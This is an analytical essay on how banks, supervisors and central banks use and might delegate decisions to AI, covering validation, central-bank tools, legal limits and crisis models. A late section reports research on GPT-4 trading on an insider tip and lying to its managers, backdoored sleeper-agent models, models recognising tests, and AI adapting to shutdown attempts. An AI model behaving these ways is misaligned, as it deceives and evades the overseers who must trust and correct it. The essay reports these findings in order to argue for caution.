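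A bank that reviews a vendor's AI system once a year will miss most versions if the vendor updates it every month. The bank could instead test every version on the same set of cases. If the system checks loan applications, for example, the bank could use 1,000 old applications for which it knows the right answer. If the current version gets 20 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, the new one is very probably worse, but if the new one gets 25 wrong, the difference could easily be chance.

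Rare errors are harder to find. A fault that affects one application in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in the test, yet it would cause about 20 wrong results at a bank with 100,000 applications a year. The bank therefore also has to monitor the system in use and limit what it can do without approval. The OCC's framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches and can step in. Having someone watch is cheaper, but it works only if that person notices the problem before it does damage.

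SR 11-7 also advised banks to track overrides, because frequent ones suggest that a model needs work. With AI, a low override rate may mean that the system is reliable or that staff have stopped reading its output. A bank could find out which by occasionally inserting a known error and counting how often staff catch it.

Errors can also accumulate when AI agents pass work to one another. If each of five steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 95% of the time. The American Banker article is mostly right that SR 11-7 was designed for individual models, but the guidance also told banks to consider how models interact. For AI agents, that means testing the whole chain as well as each part.

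Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also thinks examiners already have tools they can use on AI (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further on agentic AI (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). Either way, a bank's validators will need more authority than JPMorgan's reviewers used in 2012. They must be able to block a new version of a model if it performs worse, even when the business wants its new features and the vendor is about to withdraw the old one.

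## AI inside central banks and supervisors

Supervisors ask banks about their AI and also use it in their own work. Central banks adopted *machine learning*, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following written rules, long before ChatGPT. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) reviews the field for the G20 governments. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and which does research for them. By late 2024, only 5% of the central banks in one survey had no internal discussions about using AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a topic page from the trade publication Central Banking, reports that a 2026 survey of supervisors found a sharp rise in use. Nearly all of these uses are advisory, though one in Brazil comes close to being a default decision.

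### What the tools do

Economic statistics come out weeks or months late, so central banks have to estimate current conditions, which economists call *nowcasting*, as well as forecast future ones. AI lets them use text for nowcasting. One system sorts social media posts about prices into those that point to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither, and uses the daily balance to measure what the public expects. General language models often misread central bankers' vocabulary. When BIS researchers retrained some older models on thousands of speeches and papers, the models' accuracy rose from 50–60% to about 90%.

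In *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence*, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat (2026) at the Bank of England used a large language model to read reports of the Bank's visits to companies. The model scores changes in firms' prices and divides them among causes such as wages, other costs and demand. The latest scores show that costs rose markedly after conflict in the Middle East, but so far the increases have been less broad and persistent than in 2022. The scores are useful evidence on whether a rise in prices is temporary, which the Taylor rule could not show in 1990 or 2021. But they reflect only what firms tell the Bank, and firms don't know how long a shock will last either.

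Other Bank staff have applied the method to the Bank's own rate-setting committee. *Narratives under the microscope* (Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov, 2026) used language models to measure each member's concerns in transcripts from 2015 to 2017. Concerns about growth and about inflation both predicted votes for higher rates, but only concerns about growth explained votes for a cut.

Supervisors mostly use AI to read documents. The Federal Reserve's search tool LEX finds relevant passages in millions of files. Raven, a BIS project, reads documents on cyber security and answers questions such as whether a bank has a policy for reporting data breaches.

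Central banks also search their data for errors and suspicious payments. One method, the *isolation forest*, repeatedly splits a set of records at random. An ordinary record takes many splits to separate from the rest, but a €50 billion loan among loans of a few million separates quickly. The model flags such records, and experts check them.

In Project Aurora, the BIS tested newer methods of detecting money laundering on synthetic payment data. These methods detected up to three times as many complex schemes as the fixed rules banks use now, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. But under today's rules, 95% or more of alerts are often false. If 950 of 1,000 alerts are false, an 80% cut still leaves 190 false alerts alongside the 50 real ones, so someone has to check each alert before accusing a customer.

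Some tools help with writing. A BIS project in Toronto is building an assistant that extracts data for bank examiners and helps them produce reports. Central Banking reports that the Bank of England uses a language model to review meeting minutes, although its governor, Andrew Bailey, has "mixed feelings" about AI in communications.

The Central Bank of Brazil has gone furthest. Its system ADAM looks for borrowers whose likely losses a bank has understated. An official can then demand that the bank set aside more money, and the bank has to respond to the model's estimate. Suppose the invented bank has set aside $2 million for a loan and supervisors use that estimate to demand $10 million. Ignoring tax, the extra $8 million comes out of capital, and the bank's CET1 ratio falls from 9% to about 8.3%.

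| Use | What officials receive | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcasting, scores from text | Estimates for forecasters and committees | Advice |
| Searching and summarizing files | Selected passages, answers to questions | Advice |
| Detecting anomalies | Records or payments to check | Advice |
| Drafting and reviewing | Text to edit | Advice |
| Finding understated loan losses | Borrowers who may need larger provisions | Advice to officials, close to a default for the bank |

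The BIS report describes no AI system that works as a binding formula or a trigger. It forecasts that most central banks will use AI assistants in the near term and prepare for agents that will later take over narrowly defined tasks.

### An AI agent as cash manager

Banks settle large payments with each other one at a time, through systems such as Fedwire in the United States, using money that the central bank provides against collateral. Holding too much of this money is expensive, but holding too little delays payments, so a bank's cash manager may hold back small payments and wait for money to come in. If many banks do this at once, payments can stall.

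Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether an AI agent could manage a commercial bank's cash in a payment system. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task. They gave it written descriptions of three situations and ran each one ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Hold both | 10 |
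| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send only the $1 | 9 |
| The bank must choose its starting funds, at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 in the first period and, with 90% probability, an urgent $10 in the second. It has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each. | Start with $5 | 8 |

The last column measures how often the agent gave the same answer, not how often it was right. Aldasoro and Desai do not consider its answer to the second situation fully optimal. If the $2 arrives, the bank can send the $2 payment and still have $10 for the urgent one. If it doesn't arrive, the bank will be short of $10 whether it has sent $1 or $2. Sending only the $1 therefore carries the same chance of a shortfall and settles less.

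In the third situation, $5 is the best answer at the stated costs. It costs 7.5 cents, and another $5 would double that to guard against an unlikely delay. But in the summary of its reasoning, the agent put the chance of having to borrow later at 0.045%, counting only the case in which both incoming payments fail. One failure is enough to leave the bank short of the urgent $10, so the chance is about 1.8%. The agent still chose correctly, but underestimating the risk fortyfold could be expensive where a shortfall does more damage.

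Aldasoro and Desai also lowered the chance of the urgent payment in the first situation to 0.1%, and the agent still held back both small payments in seven of ten runs. They see a clear precautionary motive in such results. But the agent may have given little weight to the probability, since delaying two payments over a one-in-a-thousand chance looks excessive.

If every bank's agent were this cautious, payments would pile up across the system, but the experiment used only one agent, so it could not test this. Economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have warned that institutions using the same AI may act alike in a crisis. According to Payment Expert (2026), an April 2026 paper from the International Monetary Fund raises the same concern about payments and describes AI agents in that field as still experimental.

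In a final test, a newer OpenAI agent filled in an online questionnaire without help. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human involvement in such cases. This was sensible, but the question listed verifying and flagging the transfers among the possible answers, so the agent didn't have to come up with the idea itself.

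### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee with a group of agents that run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An "analyst" agent calculates the odds of each outcome implied by futures markets. An "economist" agent drafts three policy options, much as the Fed's staff do in the Tealbook. Three "member" agents study economic data, the Fed's reports on regional conditions and the real members' published interest-rate projections, then discuss the options and vote. Each member agent represents a type that the researchers found by grouping past members by traits such as their focus on inflation or jobs.

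Hou and colleagues simulated each of the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024 five times. The best version, which made the agents reason in steps of at most 30 words, matched 15 of the 16 decisions. It got the direction right every time, and its average error implies that its one miss was off by a quarter of a percentage point. The basic version matched 14. A simple statistical model got only 31% of the directions right, but that is a weak comparison, since predicting no change every time would have scored 56%.

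The agents had strong hints, because they saw the committee's own projections and the market odds from two days before each meeting, when traders often have a good idea of the outcome. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the outcome with the highest market odds was correct, so readers cannot tell whether the simulated debate added anything.

Some of the committee's decisions may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. OpenAI says the training data for the versions it sold to developers ends in October 2023, though Hou and colleagues do not name the version they used. With that cutoff, six of the 16 meetings fall within the training period, including all four at which the committee raised rates. Hou and colleagues reply that agents with a procedure for deliberation did better than models relying on their training alone. That doesn't rule out the problem, because a better procedure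 may also help a model draw on its training data. The other ten meetings are a fairer test. The system matched the committee's decision at nine or more of them, although the committee left rates unchanged at seven of the ten.

A similar system did much worse on harder meetings. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, tested it on 60 meetings since 2000 whose decisions differed from the ones just before and after. Its seven agents ran on a smaller version of GPT-4o and received neither market odds nor the members' projections. The system predicted 31 decisions correctly, one more than predicting no change every time would have, and only 4 of the 15 cuts. Most of these meetings were also in the training period, so memory alone does not guarantee a high score, at least in a small model. FedSight's better inputs and easier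 meetings probably explain much of the difference.

A perfect score would show that the AI agreed with the committee, not that it should set interest rates, because the committee can be wrong. A system that matched every decision in 2021 would have been as slow to respond to inflation as the committee was. To judge the decisions, researchers would have to estimate what inflation and unemployment would have been at other interest rates. Those estimates require a model of the economy, and the Lucas critique gives reasons to distrust such models.

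The committee could not safely follow a system like FedSight either, because FedSight uses market odds, which are traders' guesses about what the committee will do. If the committee adopted the system's answers, traders would try to predict the system while the system relied on their predictions. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman since May 2026, describes a similar "hall-of-mirrors problem" in his Jackson Hole speech, *In Our Time* (2026). It arises when markets rely on the Fed's guidance and the Fed relies on market prices.

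### Better forecasts, human deciders

In June 2024 the BIS warned that AI should not take over decisions such as setting interest rates, according to National Technology News' *BIS warns of AI overreach in decision delegation*. Some models produce results that are hard to explain, and they sometimes generate false information. Cecilia Skingsley, head of the BIS's Innovation Hub, gave another reason: "We like to hold humans accountable" (quoted in BusinessLive's *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (2024)). The technical problems will lessen as models improve, but Skingsley's objection applies even to a model that is always right. Public opinion gives it some support, as American households in a survey cited by the BIS trusted generative AI less than human-run services, especially in areas such as banking and public policy.

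Warsh is more enthusiastic about AI than the BIS is, but mainly as a way to understand the economy. In June 2026 he set up five task forces, including one on the Fed's data sources (Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026)). He suggested AI could become part of how the Fed gathers data and evaluates the economy in real time, according to the Miami Herald's *Warsh's AI task force could reshape Fed economic models*. In August he told the Jackson Hole audience that nobody understands the economy well enough to rely on a mechanical formula like the Taylor rule, "at least not yet". He promised "more reliable models and more robust rules" to guide decisions.

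In October Warsh went further, saying that AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts. The journalist Nick Timiraos reported the remark in a post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change* (2026). A month later, Warsh said that "humans must be the deciders", as Stan (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*. He was opening a conference on AI's effects on productivity and jobs, so he was stating a general principle more than a policy on interest rates.

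The two statements are compatible if AI improves the forecast and the committee still chooses the rate. But forecasting also involves choices, such as how AI itself will affect inflation. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which might allow lower interest rates. Many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for rising prices, and in November many signalled support for higher rates, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

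If an AI forecast assumes that the economy can sustain 1% more output than the staff had thought, the output gap falls by one percentage point and the Taylor rule gives an interest rate half a point lower. Whoever controls that assumption has influenced the decision before the committee meets. Members can challenge it only if the forecast lists its assumptions, as the Fed staff's forecasts do.

### What the law requires

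The Federal Reserve Act requires the Fed to record the Federal Open Market Committee's votes on open-market policy and the reasons for each action, and to include them in its annual report to Congress. The Board of Governors may delegate many functions to its members, its employees, administrative law judges or the Reserve Banks, but not rulemaking or functions that mainly concern monetary and credit policy. Software is not among the permitted recipients, so Congress would almost certainly have to change the law before an AI system could set interest rates by itself.

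The Federal Open Market Committee could legally vote for the rate an AI system recommended at every meeting. It would still have to record a reason, and "the model recommended it" would be hard to defend before Congress. British law has a similar effect because it requires the Bank of England to publish minutes showing how each member of its rate-setting committee voted.

Courts rarely review interest-rate decisions, but a bank can challenge a supervisor's order. In a 1983 case about car safety, the US Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A court could overturn an order that relied on an AI summary if the summary misstated the bank's file. The European Central Bank must also give reasons for its supervisory decisions.

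In a 2004 case about telephone regulation, a US appeals court ruled that a federal agency may not hand its decisions to an outside body without permission from Congress, but may take outside advice if it makes the final decision itself. The case concerned state regulators, and courts have not settled how the ruling applies to an AI company's product. In the European Union, a line of cases that began in 1958 lets institutions delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad discretion.

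These laws allow automatic rules. The capital triggers for weak banks are lawful because Congress and the regulators adopted them in public, and a bank can work out their effects in advance. Regulators would find it much harder to adopt a large language model this way, because nobody can predict all of its outputs from its description. Banks could also demand public comment on an AI system that set capital requirements, as they did with the stress test models.

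### Relying on AI without deciding to

The law is clearest about the final decision, but staff shape that decision earlier by choosing what officials will read. Suppose an examination team has 200 documents from a bank and uses a search tool to pick out the 20 most important. The tool is formally advisory, but if the examiners read only those 20 before writing their findings, its selection leaves the other 180 unread. If nine of the unread documents contain a serious problem, the team won't find it by using the tool. Reading 20 of the 180 at random would give the team about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the nine.

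An examiner's AI-assisted summary goes to a manager, whose own summary goes to a committee. Each person may reasonably assume that someone below has read the original. The committee can override a recommendation it disagrees with, but that power doesn't help if its members don't know that a summary left something out.

Analysts can make this change without anyone's approval. An analyst who is short of time has AI summarize the least important files first, then extends the practice when the results look good. Staff shortages also encourage this. In a 2024 survey, nearly nine in ten central banks said hiring had become harder. The American guidance on model risk is little help because it is written for the banks being supervised, and its 2026 version leaves out generative AI.

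Formal instructions to use judgement may not stop examiners from deferring to a model. Examiners supervising Silicon Valley Bank had such instructions, but some still believed they had to accept a model's output. An AI draft may be harder to reject than a numerical output because it comes with fluent reasons. An examiner who disagrees with the draft has to write a better explanation instead of just signing it.

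In 2018 an Australian court ruled, by two to one, that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A tax official had entered some details into a program, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle a debt. The tax office later demanded more interest. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a bank that received an AI-drafted order could ask whether any supervisor had considered it.

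Reliance on AI also becomes harder to reverse over time. Aldasoro and Desai list the gradual loss of staff skills among the risks of AI agents, and people who stop reading files will lose those skills too. The BIS adds that central banks depend on a handful of outside companies for the most powerful models, and that an outage could impair the banks' work. A supervisor could measure its dependence on AI by having a team complete one examination a year without it, then comparing the findings and the time taken with those of AI-assisted examinations.

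## Arguments over how fast to delegate to AI, and with what safeguards

Central banks and supervisors still use AI almost entirely for advice. Some economists think these authorities will have to delegate more to it, because banks and funds are giving AI control over trading and cash, and a crisis among such firms could be over before a committee could meet. Others would wait, because an authority that delegates its rarest decisions to AI may discover a fault in the system only during a crisis. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have made a detailed case for delegating more, though their earlier work also contains many of the best reasons for caution.

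### To run or to stay

When a shock hits, a bank or fund can stay, or it can run by selling risky assets and withdrawing money it has lent. Running protects it if a crisis follows, but if enough institutions run, they cause the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*.

In the model, an institution that runs gains and loses nothing. One that stays pays c, and receives b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of institutions that run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. If c is 3 and b is 5, an institution that stays gains 2 if the system holds and loses 3 if it fails. If θ is 0.5, the system survives unless at least half the institutions run, and everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

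They run anyway, because each institution has only a rough estimate of θ and can't see the others' estimates. Consider an institution whose estimate leaves it exactly undecided. It doesn't know whether its estimate is higher or lower than most, so as far as it can tell, any share of the others might run, from none to all, with equal probability. The chance that the system holds is then θ itself, and staying is worthwhile only if 5θ is more than 3. The tipping point is

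θ* = c/b

which here is 0.6. Any system with a resilience below 0.6 collapses, although it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to give institutions more accurate estimates of θ. The table shows the effect for the same costs, assuming errors are equally likely to fall anywhere within the stated range.

| Resilience of the system | Share that runs, with errors of up to 0.1 | Share that runs, with errors of up to 0.01 | Result |
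|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 0% | No crisis |
| 0.55 | 85% | 100% | Crisis |

Better estimates prevent needless selling when the system is sound and lead everyone to sell when it is not, but they don't change the tipping point.

AI systems may also have similar designs and learn from the same data, which would give institutions much of the same information. Bad news that everyone sees then leads each institution to expect the others to run. If the shared information is accurate enough compared with what each institution knows privately, the model no longer has a single tipping point, and the same system can survive or collapse depending on what institutions expect of one another.

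Speed does move the tipping point. Suppose people who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they are slow to sell, while AI always succeeds. If a share μ of institutions use AI, the tipping point becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

When p is 0.5, the resilience a system needs to avoid collapse is 0.3 if no institutions use AI, 0.45 if half do and 0.6 if all do. A system with a resilience of 0.4 is therefore safe when people make all the decisions but collapses when half the institutions use AI.

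This last result depends on how fast money can leave, not on who decides to move it. Online banking has the same effect, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their deposits en masse without AI. The model also doesn't represent the passage of time, because all institutions choose once, at the same moment. Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks therefore comes from their broader argument rather than the equations. The prediction is still plausible, since the first seller gets the best price and a computer can sell faster than a person. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets after small shocks by buying what others sell, so a central bank that watches daily price movements could conclude that AI has made the system safer.

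Researchers have begun to test whether AI aligns institutions' choices. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI. Agents using Q-learning, which learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. The argument about shared information therefore fits some kinds of AI much better than others, and a supervisor would need to know which kind a bank uses to manage its cash.

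### What a central bank could automate

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, want the authorities to have their own AI systems, under the staff responsible for financial stability instead of the IT department. They expect most authorities to buy these systems, because building the best ones costs too much. Several authorities could still train a common system through *federated learning*, in which each trains a copy on its own confidential data and shares only the resulting model parameters. Sharing parameters could expose the data, although Danielsson and Uthemann think nobody could work back from one to the other. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from the kind of updates that such systems can exchange, so the authorities would need further protection.

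They also propose direct links between an authority's AI and the AI of the firms it supervises. Suppose bond prices fall 5%. The authority's system queries each large firm's system about how much it would sell, estimates that these sales would lower prices by another 3%, and repeats the query with the new prices. If each extra percentage point leads to sales that lower prices by a further 0.6 points, the total fall is 5 / (1 − 0.6), or 12.5%. If those sales lower prices by 1 point or more, each further fall is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until someone outside the group steps in. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in 2024, but in this example the estimated fall would be only 9.8% after a second round of responses. Linked AI systems could go through many rounds quickly.

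Answers from a firm's AI about how it would act in a crisis are useful only if it would act that way in a real one. A bank also has a reason to prefer reassuring answers if worrying ones could raise its capital requirement, as German banks' estimates of default showed.

The boldest proposal, from Danielsson and Uthemann, is for *triggered facilities*, which would make emergency loans automatically once a market indicator reached a published threshold. Central banks usually decide case by case when to lend in a crisis, and many prefer that markets not know in advance what they will do. The facilities would be open to banks and perhaps also to other firms that are large in important markets.

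Automatic central bank lending is meant to change what institutions do before the trigger is reached. Suppose a fund expects a bond to fall from 100 to 80 and plans to sell immediately. If the central bank will automatically lend 90 against each bond once the price falls to 90, holders can raise cash without selling. The price is then less likely to reach 80, so the fund has less reason to sell. In the model, such a promise can remove the outcome in which everyone runs only because they expect everyone else to.

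In a more ambitious version, the central bank's AI would use the links to compare possible interventions and carry out the best one, either on its own or with an official watching. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that waiting for human approval could make a crisis more likely, because if a bank's AI calculates that help will come too late, running early is the safer choice.

A scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, also wants central banks to adjust their lending facilities. But it calls for a "measured" approach that combines this with other changes, including stronger circuit breakers and revised capital and liquidity requirements (ESRB, 2025).

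### The case for delay

AI has very few financial crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. For the OECD's 38 members, that implies about 44 crisis years in half a century, as many data points as a trading desk's daily results provide in nine weeks. Many of those crisis years come from the same crisis of 2008.

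Authorities may also be collecting the wrong data. Before 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for securities built from risky mortgages, and the authorities learned only afterwards which figures they should have collected. Serious crises tend to start where supervisors are not looking, because supervisors would otherwise have acted to prevent them. AI trained on past data may therefore be most reliable in ordinary times and least reliable in a crisis, a problem that Danielsson and Uthemann call *wrong-way risk*.

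The shortage of past crises for AI to learn from does not show that human officials would do better, since they have the same few to learn from. Officials have sometimes invented solutions with no precedent, though, as in Sweden in 1992, when they separated failing banks' bad loans from their good ones. The shortage is also a much weaker objection to a facility with a fixed trigger, which only has to detect a fall in prices, not understand its cause. But a fixed trigger can still be tied to the wrong measure. A facility tied to bond prices would do nothing in a crisis that began with a failed payment system.

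Another difficulty is deciding what the AI should aim for. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO won a naval war game partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could keep manoeuvring. Nobody had thought to forbid this. An instruction to protect financial stability leaves out far more, including how much taxpayers should risk to save a bank's creditors and which creditors matter most. In a severe crisis, ministers settle such questions and may change the law to do so, as the Swiss government did in 2023 when it arranged the sale of Credit Suisse.

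Advocates of delegation can reply that many tasks do have clear goals. Danielsson and Uthemann rate tasks by six criteria, three of which appear here:

| Task | Data | Objectives | Consequences of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud, checking compliance | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Routine forecasting, managing risk at individual firms | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Resolving a small failed bank | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
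| Resolving a large failed bank | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Handling a global crisis | Very rare or none | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

The table supports delegating the first tasks early and being very cautious with the last. This is hard to reconcile with the later proposal for AI that carries out crisis interventions by itself, a task that belongs in the bottom row.

If many institutions depend on the same AI, they may fail together. The top three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models at British financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). If each of ten banks has a 5% chance of misreading a shock and their errors are independent, the chance that at least five misread it is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same system and make the same error, that chance rises to one in 20.

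A supervisor that uses the same AI system as the firms it oversees may overlook the same errors. Danielsson and Uthemann advise the authorities to use different AI from the firms they supervise and to consult several vendors on important questions. That may be difficult if, as Danielsson predicts in his 2026 lecture slides, most public and private institutions end up with the same few models. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception among the authorities. People also copy one another without AI, as banks did when they bought the same mortgage securities before 2008.

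An automatic rescue may also encourage the risks it is meant to contain. Suppose lenders require a fund to put up enough of its own money to cover the largest likely fall in a bond's price. If that fall is 30%, a fund with $30 million can hold $100 million of bonds. If lenders expect the central bank's facility to stop the fall at 10%, the same fund can hold $300 million, which leaves the facility with three times as many bonds to support.

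In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) accepts that a badly designed trigger would invite gaming but argues that a good design can keep the danger low. He and Uthemann suggest setting in advance what collateral the central bank accepts and how far below its market value it lends. Those terms would protect the central bank from losses, but they would discourage a fund from gaming the trigger only if they made borrowing too expensive to be attractive in normal times. Discretion doesn't remove the problem either, because large depositors who expect a rescue like Silicon Valley Bank's have neither paid for it in advance nor met any conditions.

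A central bank may be unable to turn the AI off. A stock market can halt for a few minutes, but a bank whose payments depend on AI may not be able to function without it. Danielsson adds that AI systems at different institutions may interact, and that an AI system may anticipate and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He uses these points mainly to show that old safeguards are inadequate, but they are at least as good an argument for having a working alternative in place before delegating any function that cannot be interrupted.

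### How AI differs from earlier models

Earlier models were each built for a narrow task, so OFHEO, for example, could in principle check its stress test against actual mortgage losses. A large language model can summarize a bank's accounts, write code and recommend a rescue, and good results on one of these tasks are only weak evidence that it will do well on the others.

The old models were also easier to inspect, as Frame and colleagues' diagnosis of OFHEO's test showed. A modern AI system may have a trillion parameters, none of which has a recognizable meaning such as the effect of a high loan on the risk of default. People can ask the system to explain its output, but Danielsson warns that such explanations are partial and often incorrect. An authority that has to give a court its reasons would need fuller and more accurate explanations.

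AI's ability to act is especially important for delegation. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes a shift from systems that make a single prediction to agents that gather information, choose a strategy and execute it. A wrong forecast does no harm until someone uses it, but an agent can send a payment before anyone has read its reasoning.

Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, managed a simulated share portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an inside tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its managers about it. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that fines and the threat of prison, which restrain bankers, don't work on AI. Such penalties still work on the bank that deploys the AI if the law makes the bank responsible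 for what its systems do.

Validation relies on a model behaving in use as it did in testing, which was a safe assumption for an equation but may be wrong for AI. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment shows that tests can miss such a fault but not how often one arises by accident.

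Models can also often recognize a test. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but it could, so a supervisor who tests a bank's AI through a direct link should disguise some of the questions as ordinary business.

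### A human who can overrule the system

Many governments rely on a person to review what the AI recommends. According to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He found that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms because people assume somebody will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

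Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. One practical reason for his doubts about oversight is that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, as the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports.

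The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did worse on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative tasks.

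Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on recognizing birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who were good at the task could tell when to trust the AI, while people who were bad at it often overruled its correct answers. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before most current AI systems, but if AI keeps improving, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate alone.

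Later experiments with language models had similar results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The training was not enough to protect them from bad advice, though the sample was small.

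In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models from 2024, working alone, identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Those using the models left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the reply. To judge an AI adviser, an authority therefore has to test it together with the officials who will use it.

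None of these studies involved bank supervisors, who know their subject better than members of the public and can take longer over a decision than a doctor in an experiment. The studies also mostly measure how often answers are right, which is only part of a reviewer's purpose. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 15 of the errors but wrongly overrules 30 good decisions, so total errors rise from 50 to 65. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the reviewer is still worth having, because the total harm falls from the equivalent of 500 mistaken overrides to 380.

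Danielsson and Uthemann's objection is harder to answer for a fast crisis, because no official can check thousands of trades a second. But officials can instead set limits beforehand on how much an automatic facility may lend, to whom and against what collateral, and require a new vote to exceed them. The facility could then act within seconds while a committee decided over the following hours whether to continue. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, though a cap that is too low might not reassure anyone in a large crisis.

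### How fast to go

Systemic Risk Centre (2025), an article by Danielsson and Uthemann, argues that waiting is the greater risk. Banks that adopt AI gain an advantage in trading and cash management, so their competitors have to follow, and the article says the authorities can do little or nothing to slow this down. Supervision based on periodic reports and inspections will then fall further behind, and once banks' AI systems treat the authorities as unprepared, joining a run early becomes more attractive.

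Regulators have already restricted banks' own risk models and could restrict AI in cash management in the same way, so the claim that the authorities cannot slow banks down is too strong. Funds outside the banking system would be harder to reach. Banks have also been more cautious than the argument implies. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous (Sisodia, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*). However, the survey is two years old, and Danielsson sees the industry moving towards systems that act while people only monitor them.

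Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will set the pace. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. In their view, slowing down can provide valuable time but should not become a goal in itself. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, so that its safety does not depend on AI behaving well.

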